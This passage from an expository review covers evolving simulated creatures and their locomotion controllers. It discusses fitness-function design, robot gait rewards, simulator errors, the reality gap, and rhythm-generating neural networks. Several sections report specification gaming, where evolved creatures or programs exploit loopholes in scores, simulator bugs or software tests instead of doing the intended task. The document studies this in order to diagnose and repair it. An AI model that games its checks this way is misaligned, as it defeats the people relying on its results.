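Taylor and Massey also tried Sims's remedy of giving extra weight to movement late in the test. This helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck on single pushes fairly often. The extra weight can favor creatures that keep paddling over those that glide after one push, but only if the population contains some that paddle. Taylor and Massey suggested keeping partly separate subpopulations so that one early success could not spread to all of them, but they had not tested this enough to judge it.

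Measuring distance at several moments in the test also raised the question of which directions should count. Unless the designer picks one direction to reward, nothing encourages the creature to swim straight.

Some creatures started folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which moved the center of mass without the creature traveling. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, including the distance moved by the body part that moved least. They did not report how well that worked.

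The researchers concluded that more careful scores could presumably rule out every unwanted behavior, but that writing such scores went against their goal of generating creatures from a high-level description of the task. They considered that goal partly met because plain scores sometimes produced good swimmers, including many snake-like ones and some that moved like corkscrews. But the scores were not solely responsible for these results. The program favored oscillators when it generated random controllers, and the researchers often looked at a run after a few generations and continued it only if the creatures seemed interesting or unusual. They did not report how many runs they abandoned, so it is hard to tell how often a plain score succeeds without people choosing which runs to continue.

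### A syllabus of ten skills

Lessin, Fussell and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method*, went the other way and added human guidance on purpose. ESP stands for encapsulation, syllabus and pandemonium. The syllabus is a list of skills, in order, each with its own fitness function. Theirs had ten:

1. Move forward
2. Turn left
3. Turn right
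4. Turn toward a light
5. Move to the light
6. Strike the ground
7. Attack, by moving to the light and striking
8. Turn away from the light
9. Retreat from the light
10. Attack or retreat, depending on whether the target is vulnerable or dangerous

Once a skill has evolved, encapsulation protects it by locking its neurons and putting a multiplier on every signal that leaves them. One new neuron sets all the multipliers to a value between 0 and 1, so later skills can turn "move forward" up or down as if it were a single muscle. Pandemonium settles conflicts between skills, such as turning left and turning right, by letting whichever is more active at a given moment control the body and silencing the other.

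The basic version of the method freezes the skeleton after the first skill. A slower version lets the body keep changing, but gives a score of zero to any creature whose older skills deteriorate too far. It then gives those skills some generations to adapt to the new body. A four-legged walker that had to learn to reach upward scored at most 0.164 in ten runs with a frozen skeleton. When its body could change, one descendant grew a pair of tall limbs for reaching and scored 0.314.

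The five skills up to "move to the light" roughly match Sims's light followers, and the full list doubles the number of behaviors. But the designers had listed those behaviors in advance, and evolution only found ways to perform them. For instance, the creature that went through the full syllabus struck the ground by jumping up and landing on it, a method the score did not specify.

Several of the ten scores also needed extra terms. For turning away from a light, the researchers had to discourage an initial turn in the wrong direction. For the final skill, plain scoring produced creatures that always attacked or always retreated from a given light position, whatever the target. The researchers therefore tested each creature against both targets from *n* directions and scored it as follows:

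F = (f⁺ + 2n·f⁻) / (2n + 1)

Here f⁺ is the better of the two results, averaged over all directions, and f⁻ is the worse, averaged the same way. With four directions, a creature that always attacks has a perfect f⁺ of 1 and an f⁻ of 0, so it scores 0.11. If it learns to react correctly to both targets from just one direction, f⁻ rises to 0.25 and the score triples to 0.33. The formula works because its designers had already seen the shortcut and knew which distinction the creature had to learn.

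Lessin and colleagues defend the human input as abstract, like a syllabus for human students, and argue that writing a single traditional fitness function may demand more of the experimenter. This second comparison is not quite fair, since their method requires a fitness function for every skill. The search results support their method better. In five runs, "turn left", for which control of the body had to evolve from scratch, progressed irregularly, while "turn toward a light", which could reuse the two turning skills, developed quickly and consistently. They expected a single score for the entire behavior to fail, but did not report trying one.

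### Scores for gaits in 2025 and 2026

Engineers who train robots for practical use often prescribe much of how the robot moves. *SHOES (2026)* describes what it calls the standard recipe for four-legged robots, which rewards following a commanded speed, posture and the form of the gait. The gait terms include a timetable for a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together and each foot has to be on the ground for 56 percent of every cycle, so the resulting trot is not emergent. In *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions (2025)*, a simulated one-legged hopper gets the usual rewards for staying upright and moving forward, plus a term that stops it from travelling with its knee bent backward. The two-legged version needs two more terms.

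*LoComposition (2026)* removes the gait terms. It trains a four-legged robot with a penalty on energy use and a separate set of operating limits. The robot learns gaits that adapt to the terrain and transfer to hardware without further training. The energy penalty is still a preference, but it doesn't specify a gait. The approach draws on biomechanics, where the energy used at each speed helps explain why animals switch from walking to trotting.

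Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova (2026) found in *Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization* that adding an energy cost can be harmful. They trained two kinds of controller for a simulated four-legged robot with eight hinges: ordinary neural networks and central pattern generators, which are circuits that produce a rhythm without rhythmic input. They used three scores, which were forward speed, speed minus penalties for motor effort and hard ground contact, and a target speed combined with a target body height. They trained both kinds of controller with an evolution strategy, and also trained the networks with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

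No method was clearly best on plain speed. On the score with penalties, the pattern generators reached about 117 and the evolved networks 81, while the networks trained with PPO ended at −0.2, having learned to stay almost still. PPO networks trained for plain speed reached about 98 on the penalized score, far more than those trained on it directly. (The results caption gives the training and test scores in the reverse order, but only this reading fits the size of the numbers.) Godin-Dubois and colleagues explain that the penalty discourages large movements, which makes early learning much harder. The same thing happens to the twitcher and the motionless box when c = 20. The pattern generators did not have this problem because they almost inevitably move rhythmically, so a score that suits one controller may prevent another from learning at all.

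In *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes bodies and writes a separate training reward for each, so a long-legged body might be rewarded for jumping and a low one for rolling. The overall fitness measure is still simply distance, or height for jumping, divided by the body's volume. This approach seems to offer what Taylor and Massey wanted, a high-level description from which a program works out the details. The knowledge in those details still comes from people, through the text the model was trained on.

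On a simulated hopper, the standard body and reward scored 434 on the outer measure. Rewriting only the reward with a language model gave 428, redesigning only the body gave 609, and RoboMoRe, which does both, reached 3,777. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewards, because RoboMoRe also tells the model to make each proposal different from earlier ones. The outer measure prescribes more than distance travelled, since it also favours smaller bodies. The hopper with the redesigned body travelled less than a quarter as far as the one with the rewritten reward, but scored higher because its body had only about a sixth of the volume.

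## High scores without the intended movement

The hopper with the redesigned body outscored one that travelled more than four times as far. This kind of mismatch between score and intended movement may occur because the score rewards something its author did not intend, or because the simulator breaks the physical laws it is supposed to follow. The simulator may also follow those laws consistently but still differ from the world in which a robot has to walk.

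Different faults can produce creatures that look equally absurd on video, but repeating the test in a more accurate simulation or with a physical copy usually shows which fault is responsible. If a creature loses its advantage in the more accurate simulation, it was exploiting an error in the simulator. If it keeps the advantage and a physical copy would move the same way, the fitness function rewards the wrong thing. If only the physical copy fails, the simulator does not match the robot or the ground.

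### Falling for speed and for height

According to first-hand accounts collected by Lehman and colleagues, Sims first scored land creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

A tall creature starts the test with potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls. A thin tower that tips over without sliding moves its center of mass sideways by about half its height, so a four-metre tower gains about two metres. A single mutation that lengthens a box therefore raises the score immediately, while a working leg needs a joint, a rhythm and a foot that grips at the right moment. The simulated physics is correct, since a real tower would fall the same way.

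Sims repaired the starting state by adding the settling period before the test.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and he first scored them by the greatest height that their center of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but a few produced tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower would score nothing.

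Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their jumps scored almost ten times higher. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell headfirst, and the foot swung up as the body turned over.

Krcah's second score followed one particular block for the whole test. Suppose the pole is 70 centimetres long. When the head is on the floor and the foot points at the sky, the score reads about 70 centimetres. A safer rule would find the lowest block afresh at every moment and record the greatest height it reaches:

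Krcah's second score = greatest height of the block that was lowest at the start

safer score = greatest value, over the test, of (height of whichever block is lowest at that moment)

Under the safer rule, the somersault scores nothing because the creature's head is down whenever its foot is up. Sims's jumping score, the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part, probably worked this way. Lehman and colleagues do not report whether Krcah changed his scoring rule again.

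### Energy from nowhere

Some of Sims's swimmers revealed a different fault by reaching unrealistic speeds when they quickly twitched small body parts. His first simulator calculated motion with a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but built up errors when parts moved fast.

The textbook form of the Euler method differs from the update described earlier in one detail. It moves the body with the old velocity instead of the new one:

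new position = old position + h × old velocity

For a part that swings back and forth as if on a spring, this multiplies the energy by 1 + (2πnh)² at every step, where *n* is the number of swings per second and *h* is the time step in seconds. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, a part that swings once a second gains about 0.4 percent per step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10 percent. A real spring would add no energy. A creature in such a simulator can therefore gain extra energy by twitching faster.

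The simulator that Sims eventually published used a more accurate method, which estimated its own error and shortened the time step to keep the error small.

Sims's jumpers exploited an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it struck the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed this bug too, and the creatures then evolved jumps that obeyed the simulated physics. He warned that evolving creatures will inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding errors. He called evolution a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. Sims also released a video of "bloopers" showing some of these early creatures.

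A similar problem appeared with soft robots almost twenty years later. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) scored robots made of small deformable cubes on how far their center of mass moved during ten cycles of muscle contraction. To save computing time, the simulator adjusted its time step to the body, using shorter steps for bodies with many cubes because it treated them as less stable.

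Lehman and colleagues describe robots that shrank to a few cubes, which the simulator ran with long time steps. The lowest cubes sank into the ground between collision checks. The simulator corrected the overlap by pushing the cubes upward, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

A rough calculation shows why the long step mattered. Suppose a cube of mass *m* reaches the ground at speed *v* just after a collision check, and the ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness *k*. By the next check the cube is *vh* deep and has not slowed down. It still has all its kinetic energy, ½mv², and the simulator now adds spring energy of ½k(vh)². The free energy, as a share of what the cube brought with it, is

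kh² / m

For a one-gram cube and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, a time step of 0.3 milliseconds adds about 1 percent to the cube's energy at every bounce, and a step of 3 milliseconds adds 90 percent.

The team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. Their 2013 paper does not mention the episode, but it describes a score that multiplied distance by the share of the available space the body left empty. A tiny vibrating robot would have left nearly all of that space empty, so the multiplier would barely have lowered its score, and it would still have gained the free energy.

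Players of the video game NERO could build walls to teach their evolving robots to steer around obstacles. During development, the robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls. A little-known bug in the game's commercial engine caused this, and the developers had to work around it.

### Choosing what to repair

Changing the score to fix a simulator error is usually a mistake. If Sims had subtracted points for twitching, he would also have penalized creatures that really swam by paddling fast, and creatures could still have exploited the energy error with other movements. When the physics is right, as with the falling towers, the designer has to change either the score or the starting state.

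To stop towers from scoring by falling over, a designer could ignore the first few seconds and measure speed only after any fall is over. Sims's settling period keeps speed as the score and doesn't reward any particular gait, but it changes which bodies can succeed. Most legged animals need muscle force to stand, so a creature with loose joints and no muscle force starts the test in a heap. It has to get up before it can walk, while a low, broad creature can set off immediately. The settling period may be one reason why so many of Sims's land creatures shuffled, crawled or moved like inchworms. He did not test this, for example by starting some populations upright with their muscles on.

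A minimum body size, as in the soft-robot case, is the crudest of these fixes because it also excludes small robots that move as intended, but it is quick to add.

Designers can rarely tell from scores alone that something needs fixing. Krcah's somersaulting creatures looked like a tenfold success until he watched them. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated creatures regularly, and to check a new score for loopholes before running evolution with it. A poor result can also hide a bug. In one of their cases, controllers for a simulated robot arm took five times as long to evolve as before, because a change to the simulator had disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and whipping it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot around.

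### Sound physics, different world

The arm's movement broke no physical law, but the simulator modelled a machine that no one had meant to build. The reality gap is a subtler version of the same mismatch. Every simulator gets some friction, delay or flexibility slightly wrong, and evolution makes the consequences worse by selecting creatures that benefit from the errors. Suppose 1,000 gaits would each carry a real robot 2 metres, and the simulated distance for each is off by a random amount, typically half a metre. The best of the 1,000 will then score about 3.6 metres in simulation, but the real robot will cover only 2 metres. The gait's descendants will inherit the traits that inflated its score.

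Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack measured the gap between simulation and reality for whole robots in *Automatic Design and Manufacture of Robotic Lifeforms* (2000). They evolved bodies made of bars and motors that lengthen and shorten, and scored them by how far their center of mass moved. A 3D printer made the plastic parts, including the joints, and people only had to snap in the motors. The physical distances below are adjusted for the smaller size of the printed robots.

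| Robot | Distance in simulation | Distance on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 cm | 38.4 cm |
| Arrow | 59.6 cm | 22.5 cm |
| Pusher | 85.1 cm | 23.4 cm |

The tetrahedron matched its simulation almost exactly. The other two lost more than 60 percent of their distance because their limbs slipped on the floor. As a result, the tetrahedron, the slowest robot in simulation, was the fastest in reality. Three robots are too few to estimate how large the gap between simulation and reality usually is, but they show that it can change which design is best.

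One remedy is to add noise to the simulation. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, in detail, using measurements from the real machine. They evolved controllers to avoid obstacles and to seek light, with no noise, with noise like that on the real robot, and with twice as much. Behavior in simulation matched behavior on the robot best when the noise levels were similar. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* likewise concludes from several early studies that transfer improves as the simulated conditions approach the real ones. Wheels are easier to simulate than legs, though, because they stay on the ground. Legs repeatedly strike the ground and leave it, and simulators are least reliable when modeling contact.

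Critics of simulation objected that as robots became more complicated, accurate simulators would become too slow and too hard to build to be worthwhile. Jakobi answered with what he called minimal simulations, which model only the features the desired behavior needs and vary everything else at random between trials. A controller that depends on an unmodelled detail fails in many trials, and selection removes it. He used the method to evolve walking for a real eight-legged robot. Many roboticists now train controllers on a similar principle, called domain randomization.

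Another remedy is to predict which gaits the simulator gets wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a "transferability function" that takes a few numbers describing a solution and returns a score for how well the simulation matches reality there. The procedure works in a loop:

1. Evolve controllers in simulation.
2. Run one of them on the real robot and measure how far its behavior differs from the simulated behavior.
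3. Use all such measurements so far to estimate the transferability of controllers that have never run on the robot.
4. Select controllers for both simulated performance and estimated transferability, keeping the two scores separate.

In a longer paper on the method from the same year, the three researchers reported needing only about ten experiments on the physical robot, both for a small wheeled robot and for a four-legged walker. The method is based on the hypothesis that the best gaits in simulation are often the ones that depend most on badly modelled effects, which the Lipson and Pollack robots support. Because the search stays within the region where the simulator is reliable, it may miss a better gait outside it.

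The last remedy is to do without the simulator. *Autonomous Evolution of Dynamic Gaits with Two Quadruped Robots* (2005) describes how Gregory Hornby and colleagues at Sony evolved gaits directly on two of the company's four-legged robots, an early prototype and the robot dog AIBO. Each robot ran the evolutionary program itself and used its own sensors to measure how well each gait worked. The fastest gait covered more than 10 metres a minute, or over forty body lengths. The early gaits were somewhat sensitive to the robot and floor on which they had evolved, so the team then evolved gaits that were less sensitive to these differences, and Sony used one of them in the first AIBO it sold.

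Those early gaits were sensitive to their conditions, which shows that evolution on hardware can also adapt too closely to its environment. Lehman and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Varying the floor or swapping robots during evolution discourages this kind of overfitting, as Jakobi's random variation does in a simulator.

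### What 32 stories can show

Most of the exploits described here come from a collection by Lehman and colleagues, which contains 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. They used the field's mailing lists to ask for stories of surprising results, and offered co-authorship to those whose submissions they selected. About five of the anecdotes involve creatures that exploited the score or the simulator to move. The others include programs that evolved to exploit loopholes in software tests, as well as surprises in which nothing went wrong. In one of these, a simulated six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground flipped over and walked on its elbows.

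The stories are good evidence that such exploits occur, because they come from separate groups using different simulators, and in several cases the researchers identified the exact mechanism and removed it. They are poor evidence of how often exploits happen, because a call for good stories would bring in much the same collection whether exploits appeared in half of all runs or one in ten thousand. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. That may well be true, but stories gathered this way cannot establish it. They suggest a survey of researchers as a next step.

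Published papers are also a poor measure of how often this happens, because they mostly report the experiments that worked. The 2013 paper omits the vibrating robots, and Sims refers to his early towers in his account of the walking score only by remarking that it can be necessary to stop creatures from falling over. The nearest thing to a frequency in the early work is Taylor and Massey's remark that single-push swimmers appeared "often".

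A count of exploits would need every run, including those that researchers discarded before they fixed a bug. Cheney and colleagues did part of this work. They ran each setting 35 times, sorted the winning robots by how they moved, and publicly archived all the evolved robots, data and code so that readers could check their judgments. Researchers could classify exploits in the same way, but they would have to start before fixing the first bug.

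## Neural controllers that produce rhythm

Taylor and Massey's swimmers that pushed once and then glided had no rhythm. A joint has a limited range, so after one push the limb has to go back before it can push again. A walking leg alternates between stance, when the foot is on the ground and the leg sweeps backward to drive the body forward, and swing, when the foot is in the air and the leg returns to the front. The legs also have to be timed so that enough feet are down at any moment to hold the body up. Similarly, in a swimmer without limbs, each part of the body has to bend slightly later than the part ahead of it, so that a wave runs toward the tail and pushes the water backward.

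### Clocks, reflexes and pattern generators

The simplest source of rhythm is a clock. The controller sets the target angle of each joint to

angle = A · sin(2πft + φ)

and evolution chooses the size of the movement *A*, the frequency *f* and the joint's place in the cycle φ. Only the time *t* affects the command, so a leg that catches on a stone gets the same signals as one that swings freely. The networks in *Quadruped Evolver* were a variation on this. They received a square wave as an input, and in most experiments evolution set its period. They could shape the beat but did not have to produce it.

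A reflex chain has no clock and produces rhythm only through the loop of controller, body and sensors. Each movement causes the sensor reading that sets off the next one. When the leg has swept far enough back, a reading from its angle sensor makes the controller lift the foot and swing the leg forward. At the front, another reading makes it lower the foot and push.

*Neural Networks and Continuous Time* (2016) gives the usual definition of a central pattern generator (CPG) as a neural network that produces rhythmic output without rhythmic input from the senses or from elsewhere in the nervous system. In animals, such circuits keep producing a nearly normal pattern even without feedback from the limbs. But sensor signals can still speed up or slow the rhythm, because the rhythm consists of the changing states of the neurons. *Evolution of central pattern generators* (2008) describes influence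 in both directions in a simulated two-legged walker made of five rigid links. The circuit moves the body, the body's movement on the ground alters the circuit's timing through the sensors, and the two settle into a shared rhythm, which researchers call entrainment.

Two simple tests tell the three apart:

| Controller | Disconnect the sensors | Hold one leg back briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Rhythm continues | Commands do not change |
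| CPG with sensors | Rhythm continues | Rhythm can shift to match the leg |
| Reflex chain | Rhythm stops | Rhythm waits for the leg |

*Neuromorphic Control* (2020) describes the half-center oscillator as the basic building block of a CPG. It has two neurons that inhibit each other, and neither oscillates alone. The active neuron silences the other and would stay on without a mechanism to make them switch. In some models, the silenced neuron rebounds from the inhibition. In Matsuoka's oscillator, which the five-link walker uses, each neuron also gradually inhibits itself while active, so its activity falls and its partner takes over.

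### Two neurons that oscillate

Many evolved walkers use a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN, in which neurons feed signals back to one another and their states change smoothly. Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyzes the equation that each neuron *i* follows:

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

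- *yᵢ* is the neuron's state, and dyᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- *τᵢ* is the time constant. A neuron with a large τ responds slowly.
- −*yᵢ* is a leak. With nothing else acting on it, the state falls to 37 percent of its value after one time constant.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a state into an output between 0 and 1.
- *θⱼ* is a bias, which sets how easily neuron *j* switches on.
- *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of the connection to neuron *i* from neuron *j*. Negative weights inhibit.
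- *Iᵢ* is input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading.

The equation does not itself favor rhythm. With enough neurons, these networks can approximate any smooth pattern of change, including one that settles to a stop.

Candadai's software package *CTRNN* (2020) includes a two-neuron network that oscillates with no outside input. Both time constants are 1. Each neuron excites itself with a weight of 4.5. Neuron 2 excites neuron 1 with a weight of 1, and neuron 1 inhibits neuron 2 with a weight of −1. The biases are −2.75 and −1.75.

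This network has one resting state, y₁ = 2.75 and y₂ = 1.75, where both outputs are 0.5. For neuron 1 the incoming signals are 4.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.75, which exactly balances the leak. Now suppose the states differ from rest by small amounts x₁ and x₂. At an output of 0.5 the slope of σ is 1/4, so

dx₁/dt = (4.5/4 − 1)·x₁ + (1/4)·x₂ = 0.125·x₁ + 0.25·x₂

dx₂/dt = −0.25·x₁ + 0.125·x₂

The 0.125 terms make any deviation grow. The 0.25 terms pass it around: a rise in neuron 2 causes a rise in neuron 1, which causes a fall in neuron 2. One turn takes 2π/0.25, or about 25 time units, and the deviation grows 23-fold in that time. It can't grow forever, because outputs stay between 0 and 1, and the network has no other resting state to settle into. It ends up in a repeating cycle of about 29 time units:

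| Time | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Neuron 2 pushes neuron 1 up |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.50 | Neuron 1 pushes neuron 2 down |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.19 | Neuron 1 falls, with too little support from neuron 2 |
| 22 | 0.19 | 0.50 | Neuron 2 rises, with little inhibition from neuron 1 |
| 29 | 0.50 | 0.81 | The cycle repeats |

If neuron 1 sets the hip angle and neuron 2 sets the foot height, the leg steps. The foot is highest halfway through the forward swing and lowest halfway through the backward sweep. With time constants of 0.035 seconds, the leg would take one step per second.

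In Beer's analysis, a pair like this starts to oscillate when the products of each neuron's self-weight and the slope of its σ at rest add up to more than 2. Here the sum is 2.25. If both self-weights were 3.5, with the biases adjusted to keep the same resting outputs, the sum would be 1.75 and every oscillation would die out.

### Walking with and without sensors

In 1992 Randall Beer and John Gallagher evolved CTRNNs to control a simulated six-legged insect. Each leg had a circuit of five neurons and a sensor for the leg's angle. Every leg used the same circuit, which had 25 weights, and a few more connections linked the legs. A fully connected network of 30 neurons would have had 900 weights. Successful controllers walked with a tripod gait, in which three legs support the body while the other three swing.

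Controllers that evolved with their angle sensors always available came to depend on them, and walked badly or not at all when the sensors were removed. Controllers that evolved without sensors had to generate the rhythm internally. When the sensors were available for only part of the testing, the evolved controllers used the feedback when they had it and could walk without it. Fitness was forward progress in every case, so the sensor conditions during testing determined whether a reflex chain or a central pattern generator (CPG) evolved.

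In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*, Gallagher and Beer later studied how one sensor-dependent walker produced its rhythm. The creature had a single leg and had to walk left or right to catch falling objects. Its network had 22 neurons and 94 evolved parameters, and each of five runs took about five days on a workstation. In four of the five best creatures, the leg swung back and forth in the air when there was nothing to catch. Gallagher and Beer removed neurons from the best one and found that the swinging came mainly from two motor neurons, one for each direction, together with the leg-angle sensors.

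This loop works like a thermostat with a gap between its "on" and "off" temperatures. At middle leg angles, the two motor neurons have two stable states, "swing left" and "swing right", and stay in whichever one they are already in. Near either end of the leg's range, only one state is stable, so the circuit switches to it and the leg turns back. When the foot is down, the leg has to move the whole body instead of only itself, so stance and swing last for different lengths of time, even though no parameter in the network specifies that difference.

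In *Evolution and analysis of mixed mode neural networks for walking*, Gallagher analyzes nearly 400 single-leg controllers that evolved with unreliable sensors and a body whose physical properties could change. He calls them "mixed pattern generators".

### Evolving the rhythm before the gait

Also in 1992, Anthony Lewis, Andrew Fagg and Alan Solidum evolved a walking controller for a physical six-legged robot in two stages. They first evolved a circuit that made a single leg oscillate, then the connections that coordinated the legs. Selection could therefore reward a leg that swung back and forth before the robot could walk.

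In the late 1990s, Auke Ijspeert evolved swimming controllers in stages, modeled on the lamprey, an eel-like fish that swims by sending a wave down its body. He first evolved an oscillator for one short segment of the body, then the connections between neighboring segments, which set the delay from one to the next. If a body has ten segments and each lags the one ahead by a tenth of a cycle, the body forms one complete wave. A constant signal to the whole circuit controlled the speed, and an uneven signal to the left and right sides made the animal turn. The best evolved circuits covered a wider range of speeds than a hand-made model of the real lamprey's circuit. Ijspeert then extended the design to a simulated salamander by adding circuits for the limbs. In water, a wave traveled along its body, as in the lamprey. On land, its body bent from side to side in time with its steps, without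 a traveling wave.

Two-legged walking is harder, because the body falls over if the timing is slightly wrong. Reil and Husbands (2002), in *Evolution of Central Pattern Generators for Bipedal Walking*, tried to evolve it in a single stage. Their creature was a pair of legs joined by a link, with no feet or upper body. Ten fully connected CTRNN neurons controlled it, and six of them set target angles for the hips and knees. Evolution set the network's 100 weights, ten time constants and ten biases. The creature had no sensors for its own body, so any rhythm had to come from inside the network.

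The score was the distance from the starting point, and a test ended early if the center of gravity dropped below a set height. Reil and Husbands ran evolution 100 times, each with 50 creatures and 120 generations. Ten runs produced walkers that stayed up for the full 50 seconds, and in further trials these could walk indefinitely. The walkers covered 20.6 meters on average, compared with 7.9 for the best creatures of the other 90 runs. Some walkers swung their knees fully and others kept them straight, several were lopsided, and a few walked backward.

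In most of the failures, the neurons started at zero, drifted toward a resting state and stopped changing, and the legs moved only during the drift. Reil and Husbands then added a reward for cyclic activity, and the success rate rose from 10 to 80 percent. The number of successful walkers per hour of computing hardly improved, though, because a creature that falls early ends its test early and uses little computing time.

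Without body sensors, the walkers could walk only on flat ground. Reil and Husbands gave one of them two "ears" and evolved only the connections from the ears to the existing network. The walker turned toward a sound source by changing how far one hip swung, but its gait became unstable as it got close.

### Does a built-in oscillator give away the answer?

An oscillator at each joint builds in cyclic movement, which is a large part of what random networks would otherwise have to evolve, as Reil and Husbands's 90 failures suggest. Under a distance score, less therefore has to evolve in creatures with ready-made oscillators, such as Sims's.

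Oscillators shrink the search but leave most of the gait for evolution to find. In a six-legged creature whose legs all swing at the same frequency, five legs can each be early or late relative to the sixth. If each can take any of ten positions in the cycle, there are 100,000 possible timings, and many of them leave the body without support. Evolution can also find rhythm without oscillators, as it did in most of Miconi and Channon's runs with such creatures.

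Mathayomchan and Beer (2002), in *Center-Crossing Recurrent Neural Networks for the Evolution of Rhythmic Behavior*, offer more direct evidence. In a center-crossing network, each bias is minus half the sum of the neuron's incoming weights, so every neuron can rest at an output of 0.5, where it responds most strongly. Candadai's two neurons meet this condition exactly. In a random network, many neurons rest close to 0 or 1, where σ is almost flat. A pair resting at 0.95 would need self-weights above 21 to oscillate, but Reil and Husbands capped weights at 16. When Mathayomchan and Beer started evolution from center-crossing networks instead of random ones, good oscillating walkers evolved faster and more often, especially when mutations were small. The starting networks contained no gait and not necessarily any rhythm, but they were easier to mutate into rhythmic ones.

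These results support the reply for oscillators that evolution can retune and sensors can shift, but not for a fixed clock, which rules out some gaits. For example, if a clock sets the length of each stance, evolution can't produce a one-legged walker whose stance lasts longer because its body is heavy. A smaller search also doesn't always take less computing time, as Reil and Husbands's work shows.

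### Twenty-four legs without a central circuit

A built-in rhythm can leave the gait open even when nothing evolves. Norstein, Yasui and colleagues (2024), in *Behaviour diversity in a walking and climbing centipede-like virtual creature*, gave a simulated centipede with twelve body segments one oscillator per leg. No central circuit coordinates them. Each oscillator advances at a steady rate and receives only local feedback from the trunk near its leg. For a right leg, with θ as its place in the cycle, the basic rule is

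dθ/dt = ω + s · D · cos θ

Here ω is the steady rate, *D* is the difference in length between the right and left sides of the nearby trunk, and *s* sets the strength of the feedback. When the trunk bends toward the leg, the leg's oscillator speeds up as it approaches stance and slows down as it leaves. The leg therefore tends to push when the trunk is bent toward it, which is when pushing works best. The left leg follows the same rule with the opposite sign, so the two legs alternate. With the values Norstein and colleagues chose, a strong enough bend can stop an oscillator until the trunk straightens, so the controller is between a CPG and a reflex chain.

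A second feedback term responds to segments being pulled forward or back, and makes both legs of a pair push together. The legs started at random points in their cycles, and the controller settled into one of six gaits depending on the body and the surroundings. With one setting of the trunk muscles, lengthening the legs reversed the direction that waves of steps ran along the body. With both feedback terms, a creature that walked with alternating legs on flat ground often climbed a steep pole by moving its legs in pairs. In a longer creature with long front legs and short back legs, the front half moved its legs in pairs while the back half alternated.

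On flat ground the creature usually walked faster without the second term, which helped only in climbing. Some combinations of body and muscle setting never settled into any gait. Norstein and colleagues tuned the parameters by hand and did not compare the creature with a trained controller, so the experiment can't show how close the creature's gaits are to the best possible for its body.

### Pattern generators and reinforcement learning

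Reinforcement learning often trains feedforward policies, which compute joint commands from the current sensor readings without memory. Unless a designer adds a clock to the inputs, their rhythm has to come through the body, as in a reflex chain. Evolved controllers that only compute weighted sums of sensor readings have also walked this way, even on rough ground. Other designers put the rhythm in the reward, like the timetable for a trot in *SHOES*. Norstein and colleagues point to work from 2024 in which reinforcement learning adjusts a CPG and a single policy controls four-legged robots with many different bodies.

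In the 2026 comparison by Godin-Dubois and colleagues, the CPGs scored far higher than the PPO networks when the score included penalties, but the two differed in both controller and learning method. Among controllers trained with the same evolution strategy, the lead was much smaller, and there was no clear winner on plain speed. The PPO networks trained for plain speed also did well on the penalized score, so the built-in rhythm seems to have helped mainly at the start of learning. This fits the reply, in the dispute over whether to build rhythm in, that oscillators shrink the search.

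## Controller optimization for animated characters

An animator usually starts with a finished character, so the search optimizes only the controller. The movement has to look right as well as cover ground. Computer graphics researchers began working on this problem at about the same time as Sims, and over the next twenty years they built much more into their controllers than an oscillator at each joint.

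### Small creatures and random controllers

Sims cited two papers from 1993 that had searched for ways to move two-dimensional figures with fixed bodies. In *Spacetime constraints revisited*, Ngo and Marks studied animation in which the animator states what a figure should do and the program works out how. Existing programs made small changes to a rough initial movement, but Ngo and Marks used a genetic algorithm, which found several new movements from scratch. Their genotypes held stimulus-response pairs, rules that link a sensed situation to a movement.

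van de Panne and Fiume (1993), in *Sensor-Actuator Networks*, relied on random search. The user draws a creature from rigid links, puts springy motors in its joints and adds sensors that read only 0 or 1, such as "this foot touches the ground" or "this angle is within range". A small network connects the sensors to the motors. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and switches on, after a delay of about a tenth of a second, if the sum is positive. The delays turned out to be essential, because most creatures without them moved briefly and then stood still.

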